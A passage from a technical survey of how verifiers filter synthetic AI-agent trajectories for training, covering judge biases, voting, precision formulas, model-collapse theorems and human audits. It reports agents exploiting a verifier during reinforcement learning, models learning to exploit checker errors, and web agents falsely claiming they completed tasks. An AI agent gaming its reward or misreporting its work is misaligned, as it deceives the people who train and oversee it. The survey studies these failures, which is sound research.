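For the refund desk, a backward check would start with the reply's claim about the subscription and look for a tool response that supports it. A verifier that queries the subscription records itself would need read-only access to a copy of the database from the end of the run, because the customer might cancel the subscription the next day.

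### Why verifiers make mistakes

Language-model verifiers can be lenient towards fluent transcripts because a confident explanation becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its verdict. Zhang and colleagues argue in AgentV-RL that models train mostly on correct or nearly correct solutions, so a plausible wrong one easily misleads them.

Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in conversations. In one synthetic example, the user books a cleaning service for a new flat, then asks for a vegetarian shopping list, then changes an app's notification settings. Each message makes sense, but none depends on the one before, which defeats the purpose of a multi-turn example. The team generated 10 conversations with a rule that each message must reuse a detail from the previous turn, and 10 without it. Removing the rule changed the general quality scores by no more than 0.25 points,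 but lowered the score for links between turns by 0.85. The sample is tiny, but the same model gave all the scores, so it could detect the fault when prompted to check for it.

A language model can give higher scores to text that resembles its own writing, because it tends to assign high probability to such text. The risk is greatest when the same model writes and grades the data, as GPT-OSS-120B did for part of TOUCAN and Qwen3-32B does in *RODS*. In *HyperTool*, GLM-5.1 wrote the trajectories, but it is unclear whether an independent model judged them, because the main text names GLM-5.1 as the filter while the appendix names GPT-4o.

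A verifier that compares two trajectories may favour one because of the order in which they appear. Kwok and colleagues address this by arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing each with its neighbours, once in first place and once in second, so that a constant preference for one position cancels out on average. A filter that reads one trajectory at a time avoids this problem.

A verifier can mistake length for success, because a long record contains more apparent evidence of work. When Kwok and colleagues scored unfinished attempts step by step, the scores tended to rise with the number of steps, even in runs that failed. The rank correlation, where 1 means the score rises at every step, was 0.77 for failed runs and 0.85 for successful ones. Some of that rise is legitimate, because a failed run can still complete part of a task. But a score that mostly reflects the agent's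 progress is a weak guide to whether it finished the task correctly.

A model judge can easily miss a single contradictory line in a long transcript. Most trajectories in *HyperTool* contain 5,000 to 15,000 tokens, and some reach 60,000. Tool responses may also be too long to include in full. HyperTool's prompt tells the judge not to penalise a cut-off response unless the missing part was clearly necessary. This avoids rejecting good runs just because text was cut off, but the judge may also accept runs that the missing text would have contradicted. One remedy for long transcripts is to break verification into small checks, as the AgentV-RL verifier does.

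### Repeated verdicts and shared errors

A model can give different verdicts on the same trajectory, so developers often ask it several times. *HyperTool* uses an evidence check that keeps a trajectory only if the majority of its judge's verdicts are positive. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data solved 33.3% of a set of tool-use tasks. The figure fell to 21.1% without the evidence check and to 18.1% without the rules that remove failed executions. Because the comparison covers the whole evidence check, it doesn't show how much the voting contributed.

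Voting works well when mistakes are random. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a certain bad trajectory 20% of the time, and its verdicts are independent. The majority of three verdicts is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 6% of the time. But if the verifier usually misses the fault and accepts the trajectory 80% of the time, the majority of five accepts it 94% of the time, so voting makes the filter worse.

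Averaging numerical scores has a similar limit. For one trajectory, let $s^*$ be the score it deserves and $\bar{s}$ the average of $K$ independent scores from the verifier. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{s}-s^*)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score and $b$ is the verifier's bias, meaning how far its scores are off on average. More repetitions shrink the second term but leave $b$ unchanged. In the tests by Kwok and colleagues, 16 repetitions raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with diminishing returns, which they attribute to errors that the repetitions have in common on harder examples.

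A committee can also apply a stricter rule, such as requiring unanimous approval. When the AgentV-RL verifier guides revisions, it counts a solution as correct only if the forward and backward passes both approve it. If each pass wrongly accepted 20% of bad solutions independently, together they would accept only 4%. However, this rule also rejects more good solutions. If each pass wrongly rejected 10% of good solutions independently, together they would reject 19%. The passes' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because one model performs both.

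Shared error is most likely when the verifier is the model that wrote the trajectory. In Liang and colleagues' work, Qwen3-32B writes the user's request, the tool call, the simulated tool response and the reply, and then grades the result. Suppose a refund tool expects the amount in cents, but the model treats it as dollars. It passes 60, generates a tool response confirming a $60 refund, and writes a reply saying that $60 is on its way. When grading, the model interprets the tool's definition the same way, so it finds no inconsistency. Asking it five times, or asking about each step separately, would probably produce the same verdict.

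Their pipeline also lets the model try again up to three times after a rejection. If the model can't use a tool correctly, and the grader has an independent 20% chance of accepting each bad attempt, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four attempts will be accepted. Agents trained on the team's data improved, but this is weak evidence about the self-grading, because only 2,937 of the 390,060 training examples came from this pipeline.

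A verifier from another model family would help if it read the definition correctly, but two models can easily share a misconception. Running the call on a working refund system would be more reliable. The customer's balance would rise by 60 cents, and a simple comparison with the expected $60 would reject the run. *RODS* has this advantage even though one model writes and judges its tasks, because a program runs the reference calls in a simulated environment and returns results that the model didn't invent.

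## How a filter's errors change the training set

Three numbers determine the precision of a filtered training set. Let $g$ be the share of trajectories that are good before filtering, $a$ the share of good trajectories that the checker accepts, and $b$ the share of bad ones that it accepts. The filter keeps a fraction $ga + (1-g)b$ of all trajectories, and the good ones make up

$$\text{precision} = \frac{ga}{ga+(1-g)b}$$

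of what it keeps. The same relation is often easier to use as a ratio of good to bad trajectories:

$$\frac{\text{good kept}}{\text{bad kept}} = \frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The first factor depends only on the model that generated the data, and the second only on the checker. If $a = b$, precision stays at $g$ no matter how many trajectories the checker rejects.

### Combining two checkers

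Suppose a developer has 1,000 trajectories, of which 600 are good. A strict rule accepts 56% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A lenient language-model judge accepts 85% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones. The developer can use either filter alone, keep only the trajectories that both accept, or keep those that at least one accepts.

| Filter | Good kept | Bad kept | Total | Precision |
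|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 336 | 40 | 376 | 89% |
| Judge alone | 510 | 140 | 650 | 78% |
| Both, independent errors | 286 | 14 | 300 | 95% |
| Either, independent errors | 560 | 166 | 726 | 77% |
| Both, shared false acceptances | 286 | 40 | 326 | 88% |

If the rule and the judge make errors independently, their effects multiply. The rule improves the ratio of good to bad examples by a factor of 5.6 and the judge by a factor of 2.4, so together they improve it by a factor of 13.6.

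In the last row, every bad trajectory that passes the rule also passes the judge, so the judge removes none of the rule's 40 false acceptances. It still throws away 15% of the good trajectories, which leaves a smaller and slightly worse training set than the rule produces alone.

The judge raises precision only if it rejects a larger share of the rule's false acceptances than of the good trajectories that the rule accepts. Here it has to reject at least 7 of the 40 false acceptances. Its overall figure of 35% isn't enough to tell whether it will, because the rule already rejects most of the bad trajectories included in that figure. A developer can find out by running the judge on a labelled sample of trajectories that the rule has accepted.

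### How often checkers share mistakes

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is larger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

$n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel provided about two votes' worth of information. The formula gives that result when $\rho$ is 0.44. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

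The benefit of filtering also depends on how closely the verifier is related to the solver. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus the solver's accuracy ($g$ above). In the invented example, the rule's gain is 29 points and the judge's is 18. Across the paper's 37 models and nine sets of problems, gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. When verifying, strong solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

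These comparisons all involve language models, so they don't show how much a rule's errors overlap with a model's. There is reason to expect little overlap for the refund desk, because the two rules in the earlier example missed every skipped eligibility check and every invented promise, and a judge that reads the full record has at least a chance of catching both.

### The same checker on harder tasks

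Precision also depends on $g$, which is lower for hard tasks. The table shows results for the rule and the judge on tasks of different difficulty, with their error rates unchanged.

| Good before filtering | Rule keeps | Precision | Judge keeps | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| 60% | 38% | 89% | 65% | 78% |
| 30% | 24% | 71% | 50% | 51% |
| 10% | 15% | 38% | 40% | 21% |

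This effect may not show in an average. Suppose the 1,000 trajectories are split evenly between easy and hard tasks, and that 90% of the easy-task trajectories are good but only 30% of the hard-task ones are. The rule still keeps 376 trajectories at 89% precision. Of these, 257 come from easy tasks and 119 from hard ones, and the hard tasks account for 35 of the 40 false acceptances. Hard tasks have fallen from half of the data to about a third, and nearly 30% of their remaining examples are bad.

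Real error rates also change with difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers accepted fewer correct answers as problems became harder. One reason is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so it rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong. On hard problems, the verifier had made such a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections. As problems get harder, $a$ and $g$ in the formula therefore both fall, and precision drops further than in the table.

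### Good trajectories that disappear together

A filter's precision doesn't show which good trajectories the filter rejected. If it rejects good ones at random, the training set gets smaller but keeps the same mix, and sampling more trajectories makes up for the loss.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, tested this with programming problems. They sampled 48 programs per problem, ran unit tests, and built training sets of 944 programs each. For some sets, they excluded up to three quarters of each problem's correct programs before making the selection, which changed the trained model's success rate by only 0.03 percentage points. Replacing a quarter of the selected programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points. Random false rejections therefore did almost no harm, but every problem kept the same number of examples by design, which an ordinary filter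 does not guarantee.

A filter can also remove every example of an unusual method, such as the combined customer-and-order lookup at the refund desk. Sampling ten times as many attempts wouldn't help, because the filter would remove the new examples too.

A checker that examines every step is also more likely to discard good runs when they are long. If it wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently, and one rejection discards the whole run, it keeps 89% of good six-step runs but only 55% of good 30-step runs and 30% of good 60-step runs. The training set then contains far fewer long tasks than the developer generated.

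Filtering can remove many of the hardest problems from a training set. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a collection of mathematics solutions built by rejection sampling. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set. The collection was missing more than half of those problems, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of its examples.

One remedy is to sample hard problems more heavily. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with 2, 10 and 100 attempts for three levels of difficulty. This restores the number of hard examples but doesn't increase the share that are good. If only 10% of attempts at a task are good, 62% of the attempts that the strict rule accepts are still bad after a hundred attempts, and the extra sampling adds more of these bad examples to the training set.

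### A theorem on filtered synthetic data

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model can learn well from filtered synthetic data. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can follow when models train on other models' output.

Their mathematical setting is much simpler than an agent's work. Each example is a point with one of two labels, and the points with each label form a bell-shaped cloud. A generator labels the points and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. A verifier keeps correctly labelled points with probability $\phi$ and wrongly labelled ones with probability $\psi$, and decides on each point independently. A new linear classifier, which separates the labels with a flat boundary, then trains only on the points that the verifier kept. The theorem defines a breakdown point:

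$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

As the amount of data grows without limit, the new classifier agrees with the best possible classifier everywhere if $p < p_\star$, and disagrees with it everywhere if $p > p_\star$.

In the notation used above, $p = 1-g$, $\phi = a$ and $\psi = b$, so the condition for success becomes

$$1-g < \frac{a}{a+b} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (1-g)b < ga$$

The right-hand side means that the filter keeps more good examples than bad ones, so the condition is precision above 50%. With unlimited data, the model learns the majority label, so 51% precision is as good as 99%. The lenient judge meets this condition when at least 29% of its input is good, and the strict rule meets it when at least 15% is good.

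With limited data the change is more gradual. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in language-like tasks. They trained a small transformer to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and it was accurate to within 1% on about 20% of matrices. New models trained on up to 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. With imperfect filters, the new model overtook the original when $p_\star$ was about 0.65. By the precision formula, only about 32% of the answers it trained on were correct at that point.

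Beating the original model is a lower bar than reaching the theorem's perfect accuracy, but the result also points to a limit of the theory. In a two-label problem, each example has only one possible wrong label, so a model trained on mostly wrong labels learns the exact opposite of the truth. Wrong eigenvalues are wrong in many different ways, so the errors partly cancel out.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues found no threshold at 50% for programs either. They trained a model on 1,300 selected programs and varied the share that passed every test. The gain in problems solved was close to proportional to precision:

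| Precision of selected programs | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The training sets also contained a fixed number of known correct solutions, which may have protected the model at the lowest precision. Still, for this kind of data, raising precision from 75% to 100% helps about as much as raising it from 25% to 50%, whereas the theorem predicts no benefit from raising it above 50%.

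Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model can be a worse filter. Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and either Llama-2 or a fine-tuned Llama-3 chose which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama-2's own selections produced a model better than the original. This seems to conflict with the advantage Lu and colleagues found for different model families, but the two studies used different methods. Feng and colleagues kept the summaries that were most predictable to the selecting model, and such text may be easier to learn. Lu and colleagues' models reasoned about each answer and gave a verdict.

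### Repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the process, using the newly trained model to generate the next batch. If each new model reproduced the mix of good and bad trajectories in its training data, and $a$ and $b$ stayed the same, every round would multiply the ratio of good to bad by $a/b$. With the lenient judge, the good share would rise from 60% to 78% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three.

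Now suppose that the judge accepts 35% of bad trajectories because they contain a fault it never notices, and it rejects all the other bad ones. The first round again raises the share of good trajectories to 78%. In later rounds, the judge accepts every remaining bad trajectory, since they all contain the unnoticed fault, but still rejects 15% of the good ones at random. The good share therefore falls to 76% after the second round and 72% after the third. Measurements from the first round would be identical in the two cases.

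The most optimistic theory assumes a perfect check. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, analyse a procedure in which a model attempts each task $k$ times per round and a perfect quality check keeps a good answer if there is one. Tasks with no good answer go to an outside source, such as human annotators, whose answers need to be right only a fraction $\beta$ of the time. The next model trains on everything collected so far. For a set of $|P|$ tasks, it reaches a success rate of at least $1-\varepsilon$ with high probability after $T$ rounds if

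$$T \ge \frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta}+\frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon}+1, \qquad k \ge \frac{2\log T+\log|P|}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the total weight that training gives to each round's outside answers. For 10,000 tasks, a target of 95%, outside answers that are right 10% of the time and $\alpha = \varepsilon$, that means 58 rounds with 174 attempts per task. The guarantee covers only the tasks in the training set. It also fails without the outside answers, because a task that the model never solves would contribute nothing.

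*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that can be wrong. The model being trained is a linear regression with true parameters $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts data points that are close enough to that estimate's predictions. At first, filtering helps because it removes random errors. But if the amount of accepted data keeps growing from round to round, the fitted parameters converge to $\theta_c$, whatever the value of $\theta^\star$, and they converge faster when the verifier is stricter.

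If the refund desk's judge misread the 30-day refund policy as 20 days, early rounds would still improve the agent by removing many unrelated mistakes. In later rounds, the agent would learn to refuse refunds on day 25.

Yi and colleagues saw early gains followed by a plateau in two experiments with neural networks. In one, a model first learned to draw digits from 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its image-quality score, where lower is better, reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Yi and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected kinds of images that were harder to generate.

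In another kind of loop, a small model answers questions, a verifier checks the answers, a larger model corrects the rejected ones, and the small model trains on those corrections. The larger model never corrects mistakes that the verifier accepts. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, calculate that the error rate levels off at roughly its initial value times the share of errors that the verifier accepts. If 40% of answers are wrong at first and the verifier accepts 35% of those, the error rate levels off at about 14%.

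Only a simulation confirmed this floor, because training made the small model worse in the tests with real language models. Those tests did show that a verifier can greatly underestimate the error rate. In one training run on school mathematics, its estimate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

In experiments, repeated rounds of filtering and training have improved models when a program could check the results. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues had a model write complete computer games and kept those that launched without errors. Over three rounds, the share of launchable games rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of games absent from training. A more lenient check that accepted almost everything produced no gain in the first round. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) also found that performance improved in each round with an exact check, and that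 the variety of working programs per solved task increased. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that performance rose and then fell when the filter was a learned scoring model and the amount of data per round stayed constant.

Reinforcement learning has a different condition for success. It typically compares several attempts at the same task and makes the accepted ones more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the probability $p$ of a bad attempt changes over time:

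$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ measures the spread of the rewards. Bad attempts die out whenever $a > b$, even if most accepted attempts are bad at the start. By this measure the lenient judge, with $a-b = 0.50$, is slightly better than the strict rule, with 0.46, although the rule produces the cleaner training set. False rejections matter more here because they push the model away from good attempts, whereas a filter merely leaves those attempts out.

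This theory also assumes fixed error rates. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with incomplete unit tests, and in two of three groups of runs, the share of wrong programs that passed stayed flat instead of shrinking. A model can also learn to exploit a checker's mistakes, which raises $b$ during training.

### Where agent trajectories break the assumptions

None of these theorems covers agents, and direct evidence is scarce. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning. It found audits of checkers for agents, but no study of how those checkers' errors affect training.

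The theorems treat each example as either right or wrong, but a trajectory mixes good and bad steps. This is why Slinko and colleagues improved a model by training it on failed software runs, even though the precision of that data, judged by final outcome, was zero. Conversely, if an agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, judging by outcome labels the whole trajectory as good, including the bad step.

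An agent's mistakes also change its later inputs, whereas a wrong label in the setting that Feng and colleagues analyse leaves the input unchanged. For example, an agent that looks up the wrong order reads the wrong price, fetches the wrong policy and may then reason correctly to a wrong refund. A filter that removes every run with such a mistake also removes any examples of noticing the error and recovering, so the trained agent may not know what to do when it makes the same mistake.

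Errors on different trajectories are rarely independent, because developers sample many attempts at each task. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for rule-based checks of mathematics answers. Within groups of eight attempts at the same problem, the checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight attempts equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Some of that correlation may come from differences in problem difficulty, but attempts can also share a mistake. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found that on some problems a model fails often and gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. If the checker accepts that answer, the training set contains many copies of one mistake, and the errors no longer cancel out.

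Finally, $b$ tends to rise as the generating model improves, because the model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. In the tests by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, one verifier accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one. If $a$ stays the same, a developer who switches to the stronger model keeps the same precision only if the share of good trajectories rises from 60% to about 80%.

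## Verifier verdicts compared with human judgments

The calculations in the last section took a checker's acceptance rates for good and bad trajectories as known. To measure these rates for a real checker, people have to judge a sample of trajectories that includes some the checker rejected.

The lenient judge from the earlier example accepted 650 of 1,000 trajectories, of which 510 were good. If people read 100 of the accepted trajectories, they would find about 22 bad ones and put the judge's precision at 78%. A far stricter judge that accepted only 51 good trajectories and 14 bad ones would also score 78% in an audit of its accepted trajectories, even though it rejected 549 of the 600 good ones.

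### Web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. The agents ran on four language models and attempted 351 tasks, such as shopping, posting on forums and managing IT work, from five benchmarks. An expert reviewed each trajectory and recorded whether the agent reached the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating actions. A second annotator relabelled one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the original success label 89.3% of the time.

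The team then compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 language-model judges and of the benchmarks' own rules. Some judges saw the final page as a text outline, and others saw it as a screenshot.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, text outline | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text outline | 64.3% | 89.8% |
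| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No language-model judge reached 70% precision. For every 100 good trajectories in the pool, the rules would keep 56 of them along with 11 bad ones, while GPT-4o would keep 83 along with 36 bad ones. The rules' precision varied widely, from 25% for questions about the open web to 100% for basic tasks in workplace software.

A typical false rejection came from a question asking for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent might reply with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, but the rule accepts only the exact string "Acadia National Park". A training filter with this rule would remove every full-sentence answer.

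Such rules also underestimate some agents' success more than others'. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%. Under the rules, the order was reversed, and GPT-4o scored 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL 29.5%. If a developer pooled attempts from both models and filtered them with these rules, the weaker model would be over-represented in the training set.

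The judges' false acceptances often came from relying on the agent's own account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column, but it opened an item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one. A judge without a screenshot accepted the claim. Another agent claimed to have applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated the claim. A third had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket. It told the user that it had found the cereal, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Judges were worst at spotting side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

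*To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus, on the AgentRewardBench task. The models that write out an answer, as ordinary LLM judges do, reached 77% to 89% precision but only 35% to 65% recall. A filter built on one of them would produce much cleaner data than GPT-4o did in 2025, but it would discard between a third and two thirds of the successful runs, as the benchmarks' rules did.

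Part of that loss comes from the threshold. Each model returned a probability of success, and the study counted 0.5 or more as acceptance. Opus gave a successful run a higher probability than a failed one about 93% of the time, so a lower threshold would probably recover many good runs but reduce precision somewhat. The study also tested models built to make quick decisions. At the same threshold, Kev-4B had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall, while Jev 1.14 had 87.5% precision and 53.3% recall. Because the same threshold can give such different results across models, a developer needs labelled trajectories to set it.

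Some of the low recall may also come from mistakes in the experts' labels. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert rechecked 30 high-quality runs that AgentRewardBench labels as successful, and disputed 8 of them. In one, the agent had to open the item with a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. If the second expert is right, a perfect judge would reject all 8 and have a recall of 73% on these runs. The sample is small, so the true share of disputed labels could be from about 14% to 44%.

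### Matching an agent's actions to a reference

*ARE* (2025), from Meta, describes a verifier that gives the language model a much smaller job. The agents work on a simulated phone with email, messaging, a calendar and other apps. For every task, human annotators write down the reference actions, meaning the shortest set of actions that change something and complete the task. The verifier ignores actions that only read data, because an agent can find the same information in many ways. It checks the rest as follows:

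1. A program confirms that the agent used each data-changing tool exactly as often as the reference does.
2. For each reference action, the program looks for an agent action with the same tool and the same exact values, such as the ID of the email that the agent answers. Where the value is free text, such as the body of an email, a language model decides whether the agent's text is equivalent to the reference.
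3. If the reference action depends on earlier ones, the program confirms that the agent had already done those.
4. If the task sets a delay, such as waiting three minutes for an answer, the program checks the timing.

The run fails if any reference action has no match. After agents learned to exploit the verifier during reinforcement learning, the team added another model-based check of whether the agents' messages were sensible.

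The team compared this verifier with a simple judge on 450 human-labelled trajectories. The simple judge received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one prompt | 72% | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Program with limited model checks | 98% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These figures imply that about 140 of the 450 trajectories were good. The simple judge accepted roughly 115 of those and 100 of the 310 bad ones, which makes it almost as lenient as the invented judge in the last section. The structured verifier accepted about 130 good trajectories and only one or two bad ones. Both used the same model, so the improvement came from having a program do the counting, matching and ordering, and asking the model only narrow questions, such as whether two emails mean the same thing.

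At the refund desk, this method would catch the agent that refunds $600, reverses the payment and then refunds $60, because the run contains more payments than the reference. It could also catch the invented promise, since a message to the user counts as an action and the model compares it with the reference message. It would miss the skipped eligibility check, because that check only reads data.

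The method is limited mainly by its assumption that a task has one correct set of changes. If the reference uses the Chats app and the agent sends the same text through Messages, the verifier rejects the run. Meta's annotators wrote tasks that avoid such alternatives, so the recall of 0.95 applies to tasks designed to suit the verifier. Recall would be lower on refund tasks where either a card refund or store credit is acceptable. The labels may also hide some of these wrong rejections, because annotators recorded the verdict that the verifier *should* give, which can differ from whether the user got what they wanted. The method also needs correct reference actions for every task, which are hard to supply for large synthetic datasets.

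Test scripts for desktop tasks also reject some good runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a human audit of the scripts in the OSWorld-Verified benchmark. The audit found no bad runs among those the scripts had accepted. Among the rejected runs, two annotators found 37 and 35 good ones, and agreed on 34. In one, the agent typed commands where the script required it to use menus. In another, it saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few names, such as "Mount Hua.jpg". In a third, it added a column in position D, but the script checked only column C.

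Some studies use such scripts as the ground truth. If a model-based verifier correctly accepts the picture of Mount Huashan, these studies count its verdict as a false acceptance. The verifier tested in *Agentic Reward Modeling* appeared to have low precision for this reason.

### Phone agents, and what accuracy predicts

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 trajectories of four agents using 68 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each trajectory. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and discussed the rest until they settled on a label. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

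The team tested 30 judge variants, pairing each of six judging methods with each of five language models, and the variants' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best variant gave Gemini 3 Flash a plain prompt and up to 48 screenshots spread over the whole run, and more elaborate methods did no better. Changing the language model altered a method's accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Judge variants that were more accurate on single trajectories also tended to rank agents better. For each variant, the researchers calculated success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark and compared the resulting ranking with the human one. Ranking quality had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy and 0.00 with precision.

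A judge with excellent precision can still rank agents badly. Suppose agent A succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and agent B on 50. If a judge never accepts a bad run but accepts only half of A's successes and 80% of B's, it will count 30 successes for A and 40 for B, which reverses their order. As a training filter, the same judge would let no bad runs through, though it would discard many good ones and skew the data toward agent B's style. A developer who picks a filter by how well it ranks agents may therefore pick the wrong one.

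Wang and colleagues also used four checkers as rewards in reinforcement learning on a set of Android tasks. The more accurate the checker, the better the trained agent:

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Best success rate of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own rules | 94.6% | – | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | – | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

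The last two rows suggest that precision matters when accuracy is equal, but the evidence is weak. The gap appears between the agents' best checkpoints, but the two agents tie on the full set of tasks at the end of training. A rule-based checker also graded the trained agents, which may have inflated the rules' advantage.

The two models tended to make opposite errors. The researchers looked for trajectories that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, mostly good runs that the judges rejected, often because the final screen no longer showed what the agent had achieved earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, of which 71 were bad runs that the judges accepted. These judges often overlooked a condition in the request, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or accepted a half-finished task.

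Only 17 of Qwen's 71 stubborn false acceptances were also stubborn for GPT-5-mini. For each of the other 54, at least two of the five GPT-5-mini methods gave the correct verdict. Requiring approval from both models would remove some of these 54 runs, but it would also add GPT-5-mini's false rejections.

### Auditing both sides of a training filter

*CUA-Universe* (2026) compares the verdicts of a judge that filters training data with human judgments. The judge scores the trajectories of computer-use agents in 16 applications and keeps those that score at least 0.75. Three annotators rescored 480 accepted and 480 rejected trajectories without seeing the judge's scores. They rated 475 of the accepted trajectories as full successes and the other five as partial successes, so precision was 99.0%. They rated 25 of the rejected trajectories (5.2%) as full successes.

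The paper calls this 5.2% the false-negative rate, but it is the share of *rejected* runs that were good. To measure how much good data the filter loses, a developer needs the share of *good* runs that it rejected, which depends on how many runs it accepts overall. The judge agreed with the annotators 97.0% of the time, weighted by its real acceptance rates. This implies that it accepts a little over half of all runs and so rejects about 5% of the good ones. If it accepted only 10% of runs, with the same error rates among accepted and rejected runs, it would reject about 32% of the good ones.

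Other recent studies report similar agreement. For *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents that adapt to a user's preferences, two annotators each labelled 50 trajectories. The judge's verdicts on task completion matched their labels 97.0% of the time. The annotators labelled different trajectories, so the study doesn't show how often they would have agreed with each other.

Raw agreement can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of trajectories are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

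$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that accepts everything.

Both *CUA-Universe* and *iPrefBench* report a kappa of 0.94 for their judges. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a language model and two people marked which of 17 kinds of error were present in agents' trajectories. The model agreed with the people 88.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.538, because most kinds of error are absent from most trajectories and chance alone would produce about 74% agreement. The two people agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the model. It seems to be much harder to agree on what went wrong in a run than on whether the run succeeded. *The Art of Building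 Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* likewise reports less agreement between its verifier and people on an agent's process than on the outcome.

Agreement between a verifier and human annotators also depends on what the annotators can see. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories using exactly the information the judge received, including its instructions and a list of changes to the database. This tests the judge's reasoning fairly, but if the information leaves out something important, such as a deleted file, the judge and the experts will both miss it and agree. Lù and colleagues let their annotators open the website when the screenshots were not enough, so their labels can also reveal errors caused by information the judge lacked.

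### Audits of finished datasets

Most developers of synthetic data publish much less than this. When they or others check the data at all, they usually examine a sample of the examples that passed filtering.

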